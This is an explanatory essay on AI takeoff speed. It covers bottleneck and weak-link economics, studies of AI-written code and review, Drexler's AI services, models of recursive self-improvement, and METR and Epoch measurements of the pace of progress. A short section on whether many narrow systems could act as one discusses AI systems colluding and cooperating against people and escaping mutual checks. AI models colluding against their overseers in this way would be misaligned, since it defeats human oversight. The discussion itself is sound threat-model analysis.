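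A fair test of the dispute would use pairs of tasks that experts find about equally hard, where only one task in each pair is easy to check. One pair could be proving a theorem and choosing which theorem is worth proving. Researchers could measure how many months after reaching expert level on the easily checked task AI reaches it on the other. If that delay shrinks with each generation of models, especially as AI takes over more of AI research, the gaps are probably closing. Stronger evidence would be models reaching Epoch's employee standard on open-ended tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Toner's view would gain support if the delay stayed the same or grew even though AI was doing most of the research, or if each gap closed only after a company had built a grader or collected data for that task.

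## What would it look like for AI to overtake people one domain at a time?

If the gaps in AI's abilities close slowly, AI will take over some kinds of work years before others while people go on doing the rest, so there will be no single day on which AI passes people overall. The causes of jaggedness suggest a rough order, in which digital work that a program can check changes first, followed by messier digital work, and then by work that depends on relationships, institutions or manual skill. The stages would overlap, and the order could vary. For example, a breakthrough in robotics might let AI rewire a house before it could run the electrician's business.

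### From code to kindergartens

At some software companies, AI already writes most of the code. People choose what to build, review the changes and take responsibility when something breaks. This stage looks less dramatic to outsiders than it feels to programmers. The amount of code rises steeply, but the number of finished products rises much less. Programmers keep their job titles but spend more of the day checking code than writing it. Code also becomes very cheap, and a product that costs almost nothing adds little to economic statistics, however much people use it.

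Office work that can't be checked against a known answer would follow, such as planning a marketing campaign, managing research grants or advising on a merger. AI would have to learn how each organization works, so it would spread company by company. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discusses the effect on jobs. Narayanan describes a job as a bundle of tasks. When AI takes over some of them, employers quickly redefine the job around whatever AI still can't do. Few occupations would then disappear outright, although many firms might need fewer people in each. Bookkeeping and routine legal drafting would get much cheaper, while people who know the client or have the authority to sign could charge more. Cotra says this could go as far as human chief executives staying in charge on paper but leaving every decision to their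 AI, because all their competitors were doing the same.

The remaining work would be personal, physical or both. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give examples of tasks that seem likely to stay with people for at least several decades. These include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. They expect such work to hold back the whole economy if AI never learns to do it.

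The work still left to people would also become relatively expensive, through an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A kindergarten teacher can look after only so many children, however productive the rest of the economy gets. But as wages rise elsewhere, kindergartens have to raise theirs, or their teachers will leave. In this late stage, a household might get software, legal advice and manufactured goods for very little, and spend most of its income on care, repairs and schooling.

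### Why speeding up most of the work may not be enough

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI makes a share *p* of the work faster by a factor *s*. The accelerated part now takes *p*/*s* of a year, and the remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

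Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can get. Suppose a project takes a year. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, or about 40 days, which is about 9 times faster. Speeding up that 90% even more would hardly help, because the other 10% would still take more than five weeks. If AI speeds up only half the work by the same factor, the project still takes about six months, which is only about 2 times faster.

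The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that every project needs the same mix of work as before. These assumptions don't always hold. A team that can build prototypes for almost nothing may test ten designs instead of carefully planning one, replacing slow work with fast work. But fast work can also create more slow work, since somebody has to review the extra designs.

### What happened in software

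*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Conditions were close to ideal, since the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment.

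The company didn't reach its target until the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. They don't seem to have inflated their counts by splitting their work into smaller changes, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

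Code review then became the bottleneck. The number of changes at the company roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company dealt with this mostly by automating review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less and more often simply clicked "approve".

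Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterward. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a coarse measure of quality, and He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code accomplished. A human check slows a process down only as long as the organization insists on it, and this company reduced its checks within months. Reducing checks makes the work faster without making anyone better at reviewing it, and the bottleneck formula has no term for that choice.

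*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 other developers, and 77.8% said that the number of changes needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents also complained of low-effort submissions from newcomers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined AI's effect on finished software as well as on coding. The study combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

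Under the bottleneck formula, making coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. That share is plausible because a release also needs design, testing, coordination and decisions about what to include. The calculation is rough because a count of code changes does not measure speed, and a release today may contain more than a release did in 2023.

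Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so customers as well as developers may be a bottleneck. New products also need time to find users, and these figures cover only the first years of the technology.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have extended this reasoning from single projects to national output. In a "weak link" model, production requires many tasks, and a large amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If *σ* is zero, output depends entirely on the scarcest task. If *σ* is anywhere below one, every task is essential, so an economy with infinite software but no nurses, drivers or electricians would produce nothing.

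Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of the economy's costs, with everything else unchanged. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

When *σ* is one half, the exponent is 1 and this becomes the bottleneck formula for an infinitely fast AI, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. A lower *σ* makes the bottleneck tighter. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to mental work, which they assume is a third of US output.

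| *σ* | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the gain from infinite mental work about 18%. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, so the model's assumption fits the best-studied case so far. Still, the table shows that the gain depends heavily on this parameter. Any estimate has to come from economies where human work had no nearly free substitute, and businesses might reorganize in unfamiliar ways once they had one.

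Jones and Tonetti's full model adds AI's effect on research, which these calculations leave out. Automation helps produce new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. If machines improve as they have in US business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, but it marks the point where nothing in the model limits growth any longer.

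The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies about future growth to weak links. But someone can accept weak links and still expect much faster growth. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticizes Jones's scenarios mainly for assuming that work is automated too late, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The computer industry's past performance may be a poor guide if AI soon automates tasks that no earlier machine could do.

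Weak links limit AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can do great harm, so the dangers may arrive before the large gains. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add very little to economic output but still help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### What happens when the last bottleneck goes

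Steady automation can speed up a project very unevenly. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of a project's original work every two years and does it 100 times faster than people. After ten years, with half the work automated, the project runs about twice as fast as at the start. After 18 years, it runs about 9 times as fast. In the next two years, AI takes over the final tenth, and the project runs 100 times as fast. This last jump is so large because no slow human work remains, even though AI improved no faster in those two years than before.

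The weak-link model behaves similarly. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 when *σ* is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines can eventually do those too, growth explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so during that time nobody could tell from economic statistics which one was coming.

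A world that automated one domain at a time could therefore still have a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, if output grew modestly for decades and then doubled within a year. The change would be more sudden if the last obstacles were removed at the same time. A laboratory that automated all its human work would still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish and for patients in drug trials to recover. These waits would become the new bottlenecks and make the jump in output smaller.

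### A world of AI services

Before today's chatbots existed, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a future that fits much of this path. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that companies would develop many AI services, each performing some task with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent with its own goals that most writing about superintelligence had imagined. A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know a great deal about the world, but its job would end when the text was finished.

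Developing a new service is also a task, so companies could automate that too. Together the services could eventually do everything people can do, and Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services. No single system would need goals beyond its current task. People would still choose the goals and could have competing services check one another's work.

Drexler's proposal is about how AI is organized, and it doesn't imply that AI will improve slowly. He thought automated research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and argued that people could guide and monitor this research without slowing it down. A takeoff could therefore be very fast even if no machine were redesigning itself for its own purposes.

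The main objection to Drexler's view is that someone would soon combine the services into an agent, or ask them to design one. Drexler answered that such agents would offer no compelling value in a world that already had services for everything. Toner (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, which is that companies have strong commercial incentives to build AI that can take on long, open-ended assignments without much review. Events since 2019 mostly support the objection. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, does physics calculations, makes graphics and operates a computer, so today's unevenness is largely within general models rather than between narrow products. But people still give these models mostly limited tasks, as Drexler expected.

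Drexler accepted that dangerous agents might eventually appear, but thought superintelligent AI services would probably already exist by then and could help contain them. Whether they could help depends on which services come first. A reported flaw in a program is easy to check, so AI should learn to find flaws early. Deciding whether an AI's plan is wise, or how a government should respond to an attack, takes judgment that AI has been slower to learn. Uneven progress could therefore produce some of the dangerous services before the protective ones.

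### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control for longer. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both changed the world enormously. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

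In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said the change should be slow because an AI that books travel or runs part of a business has to learn from failures in real organizations. Those failures are expensive, and few people want to be the test subjects. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happens inside the AI companies. He thinks it is too early even to reason about companies run entirely by AI, just as nobody planning for industry in the 1760s could have predicted computers.

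Cotra replied that the effects might come late and all at once. AI companies could use their best systems almost entirely for research on better AI, so the rest of the world would see little change until those systems were very powerful. Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about whose adoption matters. Replacing every worker takes a long time because hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. But one user is enough to cause the first disaster, and criminals can use AI without waiting for regulators to approve it.

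The two did agree on some evidence that would count against a slow transition. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He would also take it seriously if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks.

The study by He and colleagues offers some support for each view. Even with unlimited tools and pressure from management, the company needed ten months to double its output. But the share of code changes it labeled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90% in little more than a year, rather than over decades. Software is the easiest case, though, because companies can test changes and undo most mistakes with little trouble. Hospitals and power grids will be a harder test of Narayanan's speed limit.

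### Could many narrow systems act as one?

In both accounts, some safety comes from AI consisting of many limited systems. But limited systems can be much more capable together, just as a company of specialists can build an airliner that no single person could. One AI might write software while others design molecules, buy supplies or persuade customers, and another might assign the work. If they shared information and pursued the same aim, the group could do much of what people fear from a single superintelligence, even if each member was useless outside its specialty.

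Nobody would have to design such a group. Toner suggests that AI might come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which can keep pursuing an outcome that none of its members chose. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* quotes a similar warning from Drexler that "coupled AI services" could develop "potentially risky agent-like behaviors", but he thought people could easily disrupt collusion between AI systems. Cotra is less confident, and told Narayanan that powerful systems with bad goals might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check.

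The bottleneck formula also applies to groups of AI systems. If every system in a group lacks the judgment to tell which projects are worth pursuing, adding a thousand more like them will not supply it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) likewise doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel will dramatically increase ability. The systems would need to cover one another's weaknesses, but those trained in similar ways tend to have similar weaknesses.

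The members would also need a reason to work together. Copies of one company's model have an obvious one when they receive the same task. A tax program and a protein-design system from rival developers would have much less reason to cooperate until a customer connected them to the same project and gave them a shared goal.

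## Could AI research done by AI turn gradual growth into an explosion?

Of the projects that groups of AI systems could cooperate on, building better AI matters most for the speed of takeoff. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since modeled the argument mathematically are less certain. Each improvement makes the AI systems doing the research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

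Some of the disagreement arises because people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" differently. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, points out that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs entirely without people. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Research without people is a much bigger step, but even that need not cause an explosion if the remaining problems get harder quickly enough.

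### The growth equation

The usual starting point is a model of research in general that Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-link calculations, published in 1995. For AI, let *S* be the level of software. When *S* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. Let *E* be research effort and *g* the yearly growth rate of *S*:

*g* = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises to compensate.

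While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire and buy equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has been normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research to keep progress steady. When growth is steady, each doubling of effort brings *λ*/*β* doublings of *S*, so researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

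Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*. Replacing *E* with *S* in the equation gives:

*g* is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Even then, progress could be dramatic in the first months, because a company that automates its research suddenly has far more researchers, so a burst of progress right after automation would not by itself show that an explosion had begun.

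### How sudden would it be?

If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio *λ*/*β* is 1.2, comfortably above the threshold, but the difference *λ* − *β* is only 0.1. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, about 15 times the first. If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes infinitely good in this model after about seven and a half years.

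Real software has limits, so the growth would end before then. With a difference of −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and the doublings have no end date. The table gives the length of each doubling as a multiple of the first.

| *λ* − *β* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
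| 0.1 | 93% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 107% | 14 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 141% | 75 | no limit |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take just under four years when the difference is 0.1 and seven years when it is −0.1. The second doubling would take 5.6 months in the first case and 6.4 in the second, and no company measures its progress precisely enough to notice that gap. People could therefore live through much of an intelligence explosion of this kind without being able to tell it from a slowdown, though with a difference of 0.5 they could tell very soon.

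### Experiments need chips too

The calculation so far treats research effort as labor alone. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and this takes a great deal of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

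Here labor includes both people and AI, and compute means the computing power available for research. Ten times the labor with the same compute gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55). To get ten times the progress from labor alone, a company would need about 66 times the labor.

In this formula, more labor can always make up for a shortage of compute, although it does so less and less efficiently. It has an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of exactly 1. A stricter limit on substitution changes the result completely. With the same starting weights and any other value of *σ*, progress is proportional to:

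(0.55 × labor^*ρ* + 0.45 × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The compute term stays the same and sets a ceiling on output.

| *σ* | Progress with ten times the labor | Progress with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times | no ceiling |
| 0.75 | 2.9 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

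Nobody knows which row is right. Cunningham and colleagues report that the best attempt to estimate *σ* for AI research, which used changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, was inconclusive. The ceilings also depend on the assumption that labor and compute are about equally scarce today. A company with huge data centers and one researcher would gain far more than 2.2 times from hiring, since most of its chips would have no useful experiments to run.

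The need for experiments raises the threshold for an explosion even if it sets no strict ceiling. If better software increases only the labor, effort rises as *S*^0.55, and growth accelerates only if *λ*/*β* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. But better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a laboratory can train twice as many on the same chips. If this worked perfectly, labor and experiments would both grow with *S*, and the threshold would fall back to 1.

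AI research done by AI on a fixed number of chips works well only if small experiments reveal what will help large models, and there is some evidence that they often don't. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes tests of individual innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Most gave small gains that were about the same at every scale, and together these improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Most of the past decade's improvement came from innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of training compute. Much of what looked like progress in software may therefore have depended on buying more chips, and a company with a fixed number of them could not repeat it.

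The same dependence makes forecasts sensitive to the supply of chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by a model at a given success rate. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, they estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the existing trend suggested. They made this forecast in November 2025, before most of the recent acceleration.

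### How strong is the loop?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for an explosion on fixed hardware in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued that past returns to AI software research look high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They considered two main obstacles, training time and the computing power needed for experiments, and thought companies could probably work around both. For example, a laboratory could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs, or improve an existing model instead of training a new one.

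Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then simulated progress after AI has fully automated the research. Their central guess for *λ*/*β* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The result also depends on how much research speeds up at the moment of automation, how much AI researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and how far software is from its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at only about 20%.

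*S* combines two kinds of improvement that may affect research differently. Tadepalli separates them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Capability gains let AI take over more research tasks, while efficiency gains let it do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Any tasks left to people would be a bottleneck, however efficient the AI was. Judging by recent trends, capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. Software explosions occurred in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about the result.

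Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They treat it as a chain with three links:

1. how much software efficiency improves with research effort, which is *λ*/*β*
2. how much efficiency raises AI's capabilities
3. how much those capabilities add to research effort

Progress accelerates without any added people or chips if the three numbers multiply to more than 1.

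For the first link, they note that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which makes *λ*/*β* about 1. They measure capabilities with Epoch's index of benchmark results, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop would then sustain itself if a gain of 4.5 points were enough to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

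Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company estimated in a 2026 survey that AI made them four times as productive. If the earlier model gave no help, each point raised productivity by about 9%, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the feedback loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may have raised productivity more than the first ones.

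These results can be reconciled because Davidson and Houlden model research that no longer involves people, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop that still depends partly on them. A better model can speed up only the work that AI does. For years, the loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself, then cross the threshold as AI takes over the last human tasks. A measurement below the threshold in 2026 is weak evidence about how strong a fully automated loop would be. METR concludes in its note on the paper that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

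When AI research becomes fully automated is a separate question from whether an explosion follows. After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted strongly toward expecting earlier automation but only moderately toward expecting an explosion. Even if AI contributes a great deal to research today, returns to research may not hold up once the easier ideas are gone.

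### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that an explosion requires AI to keep improving itself without outside help, each improvement to produce a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent all three conditions from being met, and that more of the work will be repeated or wasted as companies add agents and chips.

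Lambert takes the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century and later declined. But the growth equation already includes this brake as *β*. The forecasters in the debate all accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether this happens faster than AI adds researchers. We can't settle that with patent counts, because they reflect the work of human inventors, whose numbers didn't double with each good idea.

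Lambert's point about what AI can automate is stronger. Agents can already adjust a training program repeatedly to lower its test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. A leading model has to be good at many things at once, and Lambert says the best researchers can make many separate ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, he says more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

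In the equation, *S* is a single number that AI researchers try to raise. If they can raise only the part that is easy to measure, the loop weakens with each cycle, though Lambert doesn't estimate by how much. His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential is also hard to test without a specified scale, because software that doubles in efficiency every few months appears as a straight line on Epoch's index.

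### When AI is good at only part of the research

Uneven research skill can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. By the bottleneck formula, if AI researchers can reduce only half of the computation a model needs, they can never do more than halve the total. Progress looks explosive while they work on that half, then stalls. The same happens when a part is already near its limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast.

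An acceleration could also last but stay narrow. The loop requires only the abilities that help improve AI, so these could advance rapidly while AI's skill at nursing, management or diplomacy improved at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would bring a great many results in mathematics and software but much less change elsewhere, unless the automated researchers discovered something general, such as a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples.

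Two recent tests suggest that research judgment is uneven. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines "taste" to include choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but it provides the problem and tests only the rest. An AI designs a series of experiments for each of eight problems typical of leading AI research, and a second AI writes the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert on each task using 2.3 times less computing power, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to about 4.4. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

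The same data show different trends depending on how progress is measured. Leading models' advantage, measured by the computing they save, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have not improved any faster. Both can be true if extra computing adds little near the end of a run, because a slightly better score then saves a lot of computing. A forecaster who put only the first trend into the growth equation would expect a much earlier explosion than one who used the second.

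Models do worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers had a fairly clear preference, human researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them, but a score this close to chance is more likely to reflect poor judgment.

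In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) models takeoff around this gap and divides AI research into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments. They then try the best result at full scale, and the share of the gain that survives is called transfer. The third step is validity, or whether the improved measurements mean the model is better in real use. Transfer is easier to train for than validity, because a company can measure it by running the large experiment, while checking validity takes experience with real users.

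Bodkin starts from the model in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In the model, AI's research judgment improves by three standard deviations for every year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for validity.

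The forecast date for top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all mental work, then moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Making one kind of judgment improve six times more slowly delays the result by only 20 months because the model counts years of progress, not calendar years. Once other improvements make research run ten times as fast as in 2025, even the slow kind of judgment gains five standard deviations in a calendar year.

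Bodkin assumed, rather than measured, the figure of half a standard deviation. More importantly, the model assumes that a faster laboratory also learns more quickly what is useful in the real world. If that knowledge comes only from customers who need months to find out whether an AI has helped them, ten times as much research won't produce it ten times as quickly, and the delay could be much longer than 20 months.

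The gap could also be short-lived. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* expects AI to take over all research tasks at around the same time, except those that need vision or physical work. On this view, an AI good enough to replace the best researchers at the core of AI development would have to be good at nearly everything else too, so one missing skill would not hold it back for long.

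### Loops through chips and the physical economy

AI can also increase the number and quality of its own chips. There are three possible loops. In the software loop, AI improves its own programs and training methods. In the chip loop, it designs better chips and manufacturing methods, so the next generation of hardware runs more AI researchers. In the widest loop, which covers the whole physical economy, AI and robots build the factories, power stations and mines that produce more AI and more robots.

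The software loop is the fastest because a new program can be in use within hours. A new chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The loop through the physical economy would start more slowly still, but it depends less on finding new ideas. If robots can do all the work of building robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, even if the design never changes. Shortages of energy, materials and land then limit growth.

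The loops can also reinforce one another. In the fullest model that Cunningham and colleagues present, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the loops is greater than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would not be enough on its own, nor would an economic loop with a strength of 0.4, but together they would make progress accelerate. The acceleration would probably take years, because it would depend partly on the slower loop.

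A small version of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies, where better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Tadepalli adds that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of what they spend, so the loop currently depends on expectations of future profit and could stall if investors lost confidence. Local opposition can also slow the loop, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

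The three loops would also differ in how visible they are from outside. One company could go through a software explosion in its existing data centers with few outward signs. A chip explosion would require equipment makers and chip manufacturers in several countries to cooperate. An explosion through the whole economy would be impossible to hide, and governments would have years to respond. A software explosion that stalled could still lead to one of the slower kinds, because the automated researchers would be available to design the chips and robots.

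## What does the evidence show about the pace of progress?

A company could go through a software explosion inside its existing data centers, so outsiders would probably first notice its models improving faster. Models have been improving faster, by a wide margin on several measures. It is harder to say whether AI is causing this and whether the pace is still rising.

### Time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon from software tasks, usually as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a programmer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the horizons of later models, and the last column of the table is calculated from its figures.

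| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. In 2026 it added longer tasks to the test and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about one working week at the old rate and about three working weeks at the new one.

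A handful of models is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, but that one comparison doesn't establish a two-month doubling time. Still, the drop in doubling time from about seven months to less than four is too large for one model's unusually high score to explain.

### A single step or a lasting change?

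The average pace could be faster because progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, or because it settled at a higher but steady rate. In an intelligence explosion, the rate would keep climbing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested these possibilities in April on four measures: Epoch's index of benchmark results, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

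Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

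Two straight lines suggest that researchers found a better training method and progress moved to a faster, steady rate, which would not require help from AI. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration. The three measures that sped up also consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check.

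The faster rate might not last either. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' spending on compute. While spending on reinforcement learning is small, a company can multiply it many times without a much larger budget, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

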